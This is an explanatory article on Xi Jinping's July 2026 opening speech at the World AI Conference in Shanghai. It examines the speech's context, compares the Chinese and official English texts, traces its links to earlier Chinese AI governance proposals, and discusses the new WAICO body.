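# Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on global AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai

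## What was the conference, and why did it matter that Xi opened it?

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and general secretary of its ruling Communist Party, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai with a speech titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance". He spoke for about 20 minutes, according to *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026). He argued that no single country should dominate artificial intelligence, objected to governments "overstretching" national security to restrict the technology, endorsed open source, and promised training and other help to developing countries. He also welcomed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed in Shanghai the day before.

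WAIC, held in Shanghai since 2018, is China's largest annual AI event. It combines a trade exhibition, an academic conference and, in recent years, a meeting of governments. Xi sent a letter to the first edition but had never attended in person before 2026, and much of the commentary on the speech began by noting this.

### From industry fair to diplomatic meeting

In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The first WAIC followed in September 2018. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces the event directly to that policy. Shanghai's officials wrote their own version of the national plan in October 2017, and in their plan for 2019–2021 they listed WAIC among the "hub-type innovation platforms" that would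 bring the city talent and resources from around the world.

The state backed the conference from its first edition, held from 17 to 19 September 2018. According to USITO's *China’s top leadership endorses artificial intelligence*, the hosts included the national planning commission, the ministries of science and of industry, the internet regulator and the Shanghai government. Participants came from nearly 40 countries and regions, and more than 200 AI companies took part. Xi's letter already outlined the cooperative message of 2026. In it, Xi described AI as an opportunity for development that would also raise "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, on which countries would have to work together. He also offered to share the results of Chinese AI with other countries (He, 2018, *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world*).

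Li Qiang, then the Party secretary of Shanghai, read that letter aloud. He later became premier, the second-ranked post in the Chinese leadership, and opened the 2024 and 2025 conferences in that role.

For several years the conference drew attention mostly for its famous guests. In 2019 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, debated Elon Musk on stage. Later speakers included the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Thome found none of these Western figures at the 2026 conference and linked their absence to the wider decline in AI dialogue between the United States and China.

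The conference's diplomatic programme grew as fewer American guests attended. By 2024 the organisers had paired WAIC with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and the event's full title has included both names since. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) records that the premier began that year's address by recalling Xi's 2018 letter. The 2024 meeting issued a Shanghai Declaration on developing AI and keeping it safe. At the 2025 conference, the government released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. By the time Xi arrived in 2026, the proposal had become a signed agreement.

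### The day of the speech

The organisers chose the theme "AI Partnership for a Brighter Future". Ten days before the opening, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, explained the government's aims to reporters. According to the ministry's summary, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), China would help "Global South" countries with "capacity-building", two terms that recur throughout Chinese statements on AI.

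The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. The Chinese government counts China among them, although it is the world's second-largest economy and one of the two leading AI powers. Capacity-building, a term from development aid, here means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions it needs to use and govern AI, for example through a course for civil servants or a shared data centre.

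Xi spoke in the morning at the Grand Halls, a conference venue on the Huangpu River. Four of the visiting leaders also spoke: President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. These details come from *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), an account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that also lists Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Wang Yi, all members of the Party's Politburo, among those present. The account combines the four guests' remarks into one paragraph of praise for China, so readers can't reliably tell what each of them said.

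Xi also held separate meetings that day with Anutin, Hun Manet and Guterres. His talks with the two prime ministers extended beyond AI to telecom fraud and the border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia. *Head-of-state diplomacy shines at WAIC, fostering ties and advancing global governance consensus* (2026), a report in the Party-owned Global Times, presented this as the moment a technology showcase became a venue for head-of-state diplomacy.

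The public part of the conference took place at the exhibition halls on the city's former Expo site. Cao (2026), in *Heat, hardware and high stakes at China’s biggest World AI Conference*, described temperatures near 40°C and visitors leaving their taxis two kilometres away and walking. Resellers asked more than 1,000 yuan for tickets officially priced at 168. The black cabinets of Huawei's Atlas 950, a computing cluster that the company offers as a Chinese alternative to the American chip designer Nvidia, stood near the entrance to one hall. Elsewhere robots turned screws, played ping-pong and brewed tea. Cao places Xi's speech at the Expo Centre, but the foreign ministry and the state news agency Xinhua (2026) name the Grand Halls.

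The attendance figures are official. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives, and that about 80 were represented at the High-Level Meeting. Both totals combine countries and organisations, so neither shows how many governments came. The city also counted 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of a Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports 1,117 companies, 4,486 exhibits, more than 400,000 on-site visitors and over 3 billion online views.

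Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* gives the 400,000 as visits, so someone who came on two days would be counted twice. The 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of business that the organisers announced consists of intended purchases rather than contracts. Still, the conference has grown. It had more than five times as many companies as in 2018, and the exhibition covered more than 100,000 square metres for the first time.

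### The rivalry with the United States

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and each government treats the other's progress as a security problem. The main American tool is export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. In AI, they apply mainly to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies therefore have trouble buying the hardware used to train large models, and their government has pushed them to develop their own. Huawei's cluster is the showpiece of that effort. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) noted on the day of the speech that Washington had also begun to restrict foreign access to top models. Lim and Lim mention recent US export restrictions on the American company Anthropic's Claude models.

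Alongside the controls, the US government launched Pax Silica in late 2025, an initiative that coordinates AI supply chains among partners including Japan, Britain, Australia, India and Israel. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*).

China's biggest advantage in winning over other countries is the way its companies release their models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. If a company publishes them, the model has open weights, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Leading American models are mostly closed, so customers can use them only through services the owner controls. Chinese officials call their companies' practice "open source", a term that strictly requires more,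 such as publishing the code. The China scholar Rogier Creemers told DW, the German broadcaster, that Chinese models are quite open in weight but somewhat less open in source. For a government or company with little money, the distinction between open weights and open source may matter less than the price. The start-up Moonshot AI released its large new model, Kimi K3, to coincide with the conference.

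American politicians and companies, including Anthropic, accuse Chinese developers of building such models partly by "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese government calls the charge groundless. According to The Next Web's *Xi Jinping will give the keynote at China’s flagship AI summit*, officials in both countries had warned their own institutions against using the other side's AI systems, and Beijing had also been restricting overseas access to its best models. Those restrictions fit poorly with a speech about openness. Despite these tensions, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. In July they were preparing for what *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) described as their first government-level talks on the subject under Trump's administration.

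Then, on the morning of the speech, Trump attacked China on American television. CBS News' *Trump to give primetime speech on elections* gives the scheduled time as 9 p.m. on 16 July in Washington, which was 9 a.m. on 17 July in Shanghai. Xinhua's first bulletin on Xi's speech is timed 10:17, a little over an hour later. Cai's *China, elections and Iran* (2026) reported that Trump accused China of the "largest compromise of election data in history" and of turning American business leaders and journalists against him. He also said that China had illicitly acquired 220 million US voter files. Euronews' *Trump revives election interference claims during address to nation* (2026) pointed out that earlier reviews had found no evidence of significant interference in the 2020 election, and US intelligence agencies had said that no foreign power tried to interfere with ballots or vote-counting.

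Xi's speech was not a reply to Trump's. The foreign ministry had announced it on 13 July, and the ministry's account of the text contains nothing about elections or Trump. But the timing gave the Chinese side a convenient contrast, and news reports such as *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) covered the two addresses together.

### What Xi's presence signalled

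Chinese politics is formal about rank, and outsiders have little access to its internal debates, so they study which leaders attend which events. According to The Next Web, Xi customarily leaves trade shows to the premier. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping to attend World AI Conference for first time*, took his attendance as a sign that the leadership is giving AI higher priority, both as a source of economic growth and as a field for setting international rules. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) stressed the claim to leadership abroad. Chen saw his attendance as part of what Chinese officials now call "AI diplomacy", aimed at rallying partners across the Global South.

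These readings agree, but they all rest on the same inference from protocol. Xi may also have opened the conference simply because of who was there. The government was launching an international organisation in front of a president, two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general, and sending a deputy to host them might have looked odd. Chen Jie, a vice-mayor of Shanghai, called the 2026 conference China's first high-level diplomatic event in AI. The High-Level Meeting already existed in 2024, so the remark makes most sense if the head of state's presence is what made 2026 the first. Both explanations can be true, because the leadership itself decided that AI deserved an occasion of this kind.

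The speech was also unusual in being public. Until then Xi's fullest remarks on AI had come at Politburo study sessions, closed meetings where experts lecture the Party's top officials. The public sees only summaries of these sessions. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies made this point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialist comments on the conference, and wrote that in Shanghai Xi was addressing "both the nation and the world".

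### How a speech becomes an instruction

Within China, a speech by the general secretary carries authority through the Party, though it isn't legally binding. The Party has committees inside ministries, local governments, universities and many companies. Officials study the leader's words, cite them in their own plans and expect their superiors to judge how well they carry them out.

The first step is fast. By 20 July, three days after the speech, the Party propaganda department at Beijing Normal University had put the full text first in its weekly study pack, *理论学习周报* ("Theory Study Weekly", 2026), ahead of official commentaries on it. The pack is a routine publication, so it is good evidence of the ordinary procedure. Even a greeting can start the process. The day after Xi's 2018 letter, Li Qiang told visiting financiers that Shanghai must implement the letter's "spirit" and become a centre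 of AI development, according to Xinmin Evening News (2018).

During a visit to Shanghai in April 2025, Xi urged the city to take the lead in both developing and governing AI. On 24 July 2026, a week after the keynote, the city's Party committee adopted a set of "Opinions", a type of policy document, on making Shanghai a hub for AI development and governance. Gao Qiqi, a professor at Fudan University, describes them in the university's *After the Plenum* (2026) as an outcome of the city's efforts to implement Xi's remarks and instructions on its work. Officials are unlikely to have drafted the document from scratch in seven days, so the keynote probably did not cause it. More likely, they were already preparing the policy and Xi's visit settled its status.

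Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, wrote in the DigiChina collection that speakers on the official stage used careful language to signal policy guidance, and that companies may benefit from aligning with it. A firm that reads the signals well can hope for contracts, state finance or an easier time with regulators. But companies have to interpret the signals, because Xi's formal speeches tend to be general, and in this one he endorsed both open source and tighter control of risks without ranking them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took the call for tighter control as a warning to the industry, and expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

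## What did Xi say, and what does the Chinese text add?

Xi spoke in Chinese, and the government published an official English translation the same day. A bilingual edition of Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, prints the two languages in alternating paragraphs. The two texts mostly match, but the translators softened, sharpened or dropped something in several places. One of those changes affects how much weight China appears to give to safety.

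### Dartmouth and the "thinking machines"

Xi began with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where a group of young scholars proposed the concept of artificial intelligence. He placed it in "New Hampshire of the United States", the only time he named the country. He credited the progress since then to scientists "from around the world". He then compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which he said had each brought a leap in economic and social development.

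Xi then asked four questions. How should people get along with machines that have begun to think? How can security be ensured when algorithms take part in decisions? How can governance keep up when technology challenges ethics? And how can everyone benefit when the divide keeps widening? The last question refers to the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot.

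The newsletter Sinocism published a more literal English version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), which Anthropic's Claude translated and the newsletter edited. It differs from the official translation in two places. In Chinese, Xi asked how governance is to "keep up" with ethical challenges, which suggests that it may fall behind. The official translation refers to tackling those challenges "through adaptive governance", which replaces the difficulty with a remedy. In the question about algorithms, the official translation uses "security" and Sinocism uses "safety". Both are correct because the Chinese word *anquan* covers protection from accidents as well as from enemies. In Chinese AI policy, it is often unclear which one an official means.

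Xi did not directly answer his question about thinking machines. The closest he came was a later remark that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity", a description that fits poorly with a machine that thinks. Arcesati, writing in the DigiChina collection, takes the question as a sign that the leadership sees a future in which people find ways to collaborate with machine intelligence.

The questions quickly became standard topics in China. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, said in CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) that researchers around the world need to focus on these issues. The overseas edition of People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran a series on them. Its instalment on ethics, published a week after the speech, included a column about students who leave their homework to AI and may lose the habit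 of thinking for themselves.

### Advice without an addressee

Xi then offered four *yijian*, a word that can mean opinions or suggestions. The official English version has "four observations", but "suggestions" fits better because he urges somebody to do something in almost every sentence.

It is often unclear who is supposed to act. Xi introduced the four points by saying what "all countries" should do, but most of the sentences that follow have no subject, as Chinese grammar allows. They open with *yao*, which can mean "should" or "must". The translators added "we" and varied the verb, writing that "we should" encourage open source but "we must" help the Global South. The Chinese has *yao* in both places, so the English "must" is not evidence that Xi gave helping the Global South a higher priority.

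Xi asked countries to encourage open source and sharing, promote AI research and its use in industry, and modernise old industries while planning for new ones. These requests do not oblige any government or company to publish a model. Much of the wording, including the sequence of "traditional", "emerging" and "future" industries, comes from China's own industrial policy.

On security, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". He put these under the heading "secure and controllable", a standard phrase in Chinese AI policy. Arcesati points out that "control" in such documents can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for home-grown technology. The translators wrote that "we should put in place" these systems, which is a little firmer than the Chinese, where Xi spoke of promoting their construction.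 He then asked countries to join in opposing the "overstretching" of national security.

### Whose values should shape AI?

Xi made culture a separate point, alongside growth and security. He said AI should not "erode or undermine" the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of each country's culture, and that it should help civilisations understand and learn from one another in what he called a "garden of civilizations".

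The concern has a practical basis, because language models learn from text, and much of the available text is in English and a few other large languages. A model may handle a smaller language badly, or answer questions about its speakers with assumptions learned from text in other languages. Xue read the passage this way on CCTV, saying many developing countries have languages and cultures that may not be sufficiently represented.

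Cultural diversity can also have a political meaning. The conference host issued a Chair's Statement on the same day, and the overseas edition of People's Daily printed it beside the speech. Its clause on culture calls for respect for differences in "social systems" (社会制度) as well as in history and culture. In Chinese diplomacy, that term includes a country's form of government. A government could therefore cite diversity as a reason to fund a model in a local language or to demand that foreign models not criticise its rule. Xi did not mention social systems or give examples, so his wording is compatible with both uses.

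He also said that "humanity's common values" must shape the values of AI. He did not list these values in Shanghai, but the phrase is an established one that refers to six: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. *Shared values help to build consensus* (Cao Desheng, 2021) reports that Xi introduced the idea at the UN General Assembly in 2015. The six values appear in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), the statement of principles on AI that Xi put forward in October 2023.

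The list includes democracy, but each state can decide what that means. Wang Tingyou, a professor of Marxism at Renmin University, argues in the Wilson Center's *Chinese Values vs. Western Values* that China's "common values" are not the West's "universal values", though a Western reader could take the list for a set of liberal principles. In a 2023 speech reported by China's State Council, Xi called on countries to appreciate how different civilisations perceive values and not to impose their own.

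That makes the request hard to carry out. Developers shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training text, writing rules for its answers and rewarding the answers they prefer. At each step somebody has to decide what a value requires in a particular case, such as what "freedom" requires when a user asks about a banned newspaper, and Xi did not say who should decide. If every state decides for itself, the common values will produce different systems in different countries, but letting one group of developers decide for everyone may do the damage to cultural diversity that Xi warned against.

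Zhang, a professor in Wuhan whose work had state funding, argues that the common values are based on Chinese values, and identifies them with the "core socialist values" that the Party promotes at home (Zhang 2022). This is one scholar's interpretation, and it does not show that Xi wants foreign models to follow Party doctrine, but it does give other countries a reason to ask whether the "common" values are neutral.

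Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks that officials in Washington will dismiss the passage on culture but that they are not its audience. The fear of exclusion is more real for countries without leading AI companies. She doubts that Beijing would apply the principle against its own political interests, and uses Taiwan as a test case. Developers there are building a language model from Taiwanese government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on models from the mainland. It is hard to imagine the Chinese government supporting that, and Xi's wording would not oblige it to, since he defended the cultures of "countries" and Beijing does not regard Taiwan as one.

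### The United Nations and a global framework

Xi's last point was about international rules. He called AI an "invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". The Chinese text is closer to "the shared wisdom and precious wealth of all humanity", which more clearly implies that AI belongs to everyone. He then asked countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree on a global framework "at an early date". He also asked them to help the Global South build its capacity and so avoid a "new historical injustice".

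In the official English version, Xi asked countries to "recognize" the important role of the United Nations. In Chinese he asked them to bring that role into effect (切实发挥), which demands more. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in a state magazine, credited him with recognising the UN's "central role", but Xi said "important". The stronger phrase, "core role", is in the Chair's Statement. The difference is thin evidence of a change in policy, because on the same day the same government issued that statement and Xi told Guterres that he wanted to uphold the UN's authority. Still, a country that had just founded its own AI organisation might have reason to choose the weaker word.

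### Equal weight, or great emphasis?

Xi then turned to China's own record, mentioning the five-year plan that began in 2026 and the "AI Plus" initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy. He valued China's "core smart economy industries" at more than 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $150 billion. China Today gives a figure of over 1.2 trillion yuan for core AI industries in 2025. His phrase for the country's new calling card, 中国智造, is a pun that replaces the "make" in "Made in China" with a character for "intelligence" that sounds the same. The English version translates it as "Intelligent Manufacturing in China".

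The next passage contains the most important difference between the two texts. In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, Xi said that China has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The English keeps the emphasis on safety but leaves out the equal weight given to development.

The 2023 Initiative uses the same Chinese formula, and its official English version translates it more exactly, as "equal emphasis on development and security". Nobody has explained why the speech was translated differently. The change may have been an attempt to reassure foreign listeners, or just a looser style for a speech. The Chinese text is the better guide to policy because Chinese officials study and apply that version. Both versions include Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which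 illustrates the balance.

He also listed China's earlier proposals on AI governance and called them "international public goods". He ended the list by saying that China keeps supplying "Chinese solutions" (中国方案). The English version says only that China has been "contributing steadily" to global AI governance, so foreign listeners missed the suggestion that China is offering its own designs for others to adopt.

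### Whose solo?

Straight after this list, Xi cited a saying that one string cannot make music and one tree cannot make a forest. Most news reports quoted his line that AI's development ought not to be, in the official English, "a solo performance by a single country, but a symphony of international cooperation".

News agencies translated Xi's remark differently. Ng and Chan's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, has "any single country" and "global cooperation". "Global" is the more literal translation of Xi's word. PTI's *AI should not be 'solo performance' but 'symphony of global collaboration'* (2026) has "one country". The Chinese phrase is 某个国家, "some country" or "a certain country". Speakers can use it to hint at a particular country without naming it, so it sounds slightly more pointed than "any".

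Paraphrases changed the meaning more than translations did. The Jakarta Post's *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026) quotes the official wording, but not in its headline. DW also wrote "dominate", and a South China Morning Post headline used "monopolise". Neither word is in the speech, which uses the image of a soloist, someone who plays without others rather than controlling what they play.

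Many reporters took the remarks as a reference to the United States. Financial News' *Xi Jinping Says AI Development Should Be a Symphony* (2026) said they were "widely seen" as aimed at the United States, while AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that Xi avoided naming Washington. The context supports the reporters' reading, because American export controls were the main dispute between the two countries over AI and Xi had just objected to the overuse of national security.

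The sentence alone doesn't show whether Xi was criticising Washington, however. In *Towards a Community of Common Destiny and A New Future for Asia* (2015), he used the same image to reassure countries that feared Chinese control, promising that the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, would be "a real chorus" and "not a solo for China itself". In Shanghai he used the line immediately before welcoming WAICO, whose members might have had the same fear. He could have meant both to criticise Washington and to reassure those members.

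The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs leaves out the line about the solo and the symphony, going straight from China's public goods to WAICO. The Chinese summary in People's Daily does the same. Both also omit the mention of Dartmouth, so neither refers to the United States. Summaries have to cut something, but the choice suggests that the government did not see the line as the core of its message.

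### The promises and the close

Xi then announced that over the next five years China would offer 5,000 training places to people from developing countries, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and provide a weather-warning system for 30 countries. This is the only part of the speech with numbers that outsiders can later check.

He closed with a warning about speed. In the Chinese text, he says that the faster AI advances, the more firmly its direction must be set, the more precisely regulators must judge how far to go, and the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control, where nobody can direct or stop an AI system. The official English has most of the same elements but says only that AI is advancing "at a staggering speed". It also asks for "precise and effective" governance, while the Chinese refers to getting the degree of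 regulation right (尺度), which warns against too much as well as too little.

### What Xi left out

Xi asked for laws and a global framework but proposed no binding limits. He named no forbidden use, no level of capability at which developers should stop, and no body to enforce a rule. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina collection that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had urged the UN in 2025 to set binding thresholds for AI.

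The 2023 Initiative asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing AI for military use. Neither the speech nor the Chair's Statement contains a comparable request.

Xi spoke about AI's risks in general terms, mentioning malicious use, loss of control, harm to cultures and the widening divide. He did not mention cyberattacks, terrorism or unemployment, although his 2018 letter to the conference had raised employment. The Chair's Statement is more specific, warning of threats to finance, power, telecoms and transport, and of terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. It calls for limits on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may decide. It also asks leading AI companies to put guardrails on their models, whereas Xi made no direct request of companies.

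Xi made no offer to Washington either. He invited "all parties" to work with China but did not mention the planned talks with the United States. After Trump's visit in May, People's Daily had called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Tian reported in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. Lu considers AI safety one of the few areas where the two countries' interests may begin to overlap.

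## How much of the speech was new, and how much repeated earlier Chinese proposals?

Most of what Xi asked other countries to do in Shanghai was already in documents that China had issued or sponsored since October 2023. He named several of them in the speech: his own Global AI Governance Initiative, a UN General Assembly resolution, an action plan on capacity-building, an "AI Plus" initiative for international cooperation and the proposal to found WAICO. The first four are not legally binding.

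Xi left out the Global AI Governance Action Plan, the 13-point document released at the same conference a year earlier, even though it is the most detailed of China's own proposals. The government had included it in a similar list a month before the speech. Xi may have omitted it simply because a 20-minute speech has to be selective.

### The documents behind the speech

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry's English text is dated two days later. China then sent the Initiative to the UN secretary-general with the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), which put the text on record at the UN but did not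 make it UN policy. The Initiative contains eleven suggestions on subjects from privacy to military use.

China had published on AI governance before the Initiative. The foreign ministry's catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, starts with a position paper on AI ethics from November 2022. But Xi announced the Initiative himself, and both the June 2026 white paper and the Shanghai speech put it first among China's proposals on AI.

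The UN resolution has more authority because other governments accepted it. China tabled the text. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, a speech at a UN meeting in September 2024, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the resolution had 143 co-sponsors and was adopted unanimously. The UN General Assembly's record for 1 July 2024 lists it as "Adopted without vote", meaning no country asked for a vote. The United States supported the resolution, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. The Assembly had adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024.

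Resolutions of this kind are recommendations. In *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly "encourages" countries to train people, share knowledge and set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centres. It refers to technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so it gives no country a claim to chips or models that another refuses to sell. The resolution also excludes military AI. It refers several times to human rights, a phrase absent from the Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and Xi's speech. China probably had to accept this language to win such broad support.

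Wang used the September meeting to announce how China would carry out the resolution. The *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024), dated 27 September, has five goals and ten actions for China. Nine of the ten are things that China or its government "is ready to" do, such as build joint laboratories or develop language data. The only numerical commitment was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China had already held a first workshop in Shanghai, which nearly 40 countries attended. China and Zambia also started a Group of Friends, an informal club of UN members, according to a summary of a United Nations (2025) side event.

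The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) is dated 26 July, the day Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO. The plan, whose formal publisher was the conference, calls on "all parties" to act. It covers practical matters that Xi later left out, including water and energy standards for AI and the use of AI in public services. China proposed the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 23 September at a UN meeting where Li gave the *Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting* (2025). The initiative is named after China's domestic AI Plus campaign and invites other countries to run similar campaigns in health, research, industry, culture and education. It contains no budget, deadline or target.

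Xi himself first spoke about WAICO on 1 November 2025, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025), at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. In *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025), the text of those remarks, he hoped that the organisation would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. In Shanghai he listed the same three items in the same order (发展战略、治理规则、技术标准), but asked all countries to coordinate them as part of a global framework, where at APEC they had described WAICO's work. He also presented China, rather than WAICO, as the supplier of the public goods.

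The last document before the speech was the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper, or formal statement of government policy, that Xinhua dates to 17 June. It covers subjects from peacekeeping to biodiversity, with two paragraphs devoted to AI. Yet its title is close to that of Xi's speech, and two of the speech's most quoted phrases have precedents in it.

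### Five ideas in three texts

The Initiative, the Action Plan and the speech have much in common, which makes their differences easier to see. The phrases below come from the official English versions. Small differences in wording may come from translation, so only the larger changes are worth interpreting.

| Idea | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
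| Sovereignty | "respect other countries' national sovereignty" | "respecting national sovereignty" | The word does not occur |
| Technological barriers | Against "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Against "overstretching the national security concept" |
| Role of the UN | Talks "within the United Nations framework" on a new institution | The UN as "the main channel" | The UN's "important role" |
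| Developing countries | "provide assistance to developing countries" | Help in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" | "help Global South countries with capacity building" |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "controllability" | "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" |

The most surprising omission is the word "sovereignty". In its 2023 proposal, China linked sovereignty to a duty for anyone supplying AI products abroad to obey the receiving country's laws. In the same paragraph, it opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's "social systems". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, China's framework for AI governance puts sovereignty and state control first and offers few commitments on individual rights.

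In Shanghai, Xi spoke of protecting each country's culture, which is a gentler argument for letting countries go their own way than sovereignty. China had not dropped the principle of sovereign equality, however. The June white paper lists it first among the five concepts of the Global Governance Initiative, a broader proposal that Xi made in 2025. The speech gave less attention to individual rights than the earlier texts did. The Global AI Governance Initiative has separate paragraphs on personal privacy and discrimination, and the Action Plan covers both, but Xi mentioned neither.

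The tone on technological barriers softened and then hardened again. The 2023 text accuses unnamed states of forming "exclusive groups" and disrupting the supply chain. In September 2024, Wang Yi urged countries not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate". The Action Plan calls for fewer barriers without blaming anyone, perhaps because the conference issued it hoping for wide support.

In 2026 Xi criticized the use of national security to justify restrictions on AI. The white paper had already accused some countries of having "overstretched the concept of national security" to contain others, but it was referring to trade and technology in general. Xi applied the complaint to AI and left out the white paper's charge that the aim was to suppress other countries' progress. His speech is therefore more pointed than the Action Plan but more restrained than the white paper.

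### Did China lower its ambitions for the UN?

The UN's place changed more in substance than in wording. In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. A year later Wang went further, saying a mechanism in which all countries participate "should be established within the U.N. framework". WAICO, the body China eventually founded, is not part of the UN. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as running alongside the UN's own process, which included a meeting in Geneva two weeks before the conference.

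Chinese officials see no contradiction between supporting the UN and proposing a new AI organisation. At the press conference for the white paper, Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the national planning commission, still called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). In the white paper, the government promised to support a "central role" for the UN. Wang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, highlighted the paper's assurance that the existing international system needs no replacement. The government also used the paper to urge countries to uphold the UN-centred order "instead of reinventing the wheel", but then listed its own proposal for a new AI organisation among China's contributions.

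The two positions are compatible if WAICO mainly trains people and builds infrastructure while the UN handles rules. But at APEC, Xi had included "governance rules" in WAICO's work.

Xi's use of "important" rather than "central" for the UN's role is limited evidence that China's priorities had changed. The 2024 resolution, which China wrote, already called the UN's role in AI capacity-building "important" and used "central and coordinating" only for its role in development cooperation in general. A better sign of change is that Xi gave WAICO a paragraph but didn't mention the two new UN mechanisms that China had backed by name in the Action Plan, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

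### What Xi added in July

China's offers of help to developing countries became more concrete. The 2023 promise of "assistance" included nothing measurable. In 2024 China committed to ten workshops, and in 2026 Xi went further by offering training places, centres and weather warnings. Training and centres were already in the UN resolution, but the numbers were new.

The moral language also became stronger. The white paper describes the control of world affairs by a few countries as one of several "long-standing historical injustices", and uses the same term for Africa's under-representation on the UN Security Council. Xi warned that AI could create a *new* injustice. But he dropped a more demanding formula from the Initiative, in which China had called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" and a greater say for developing countries. In Shanghai he offered them help and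 did not mention their voting power or representation.

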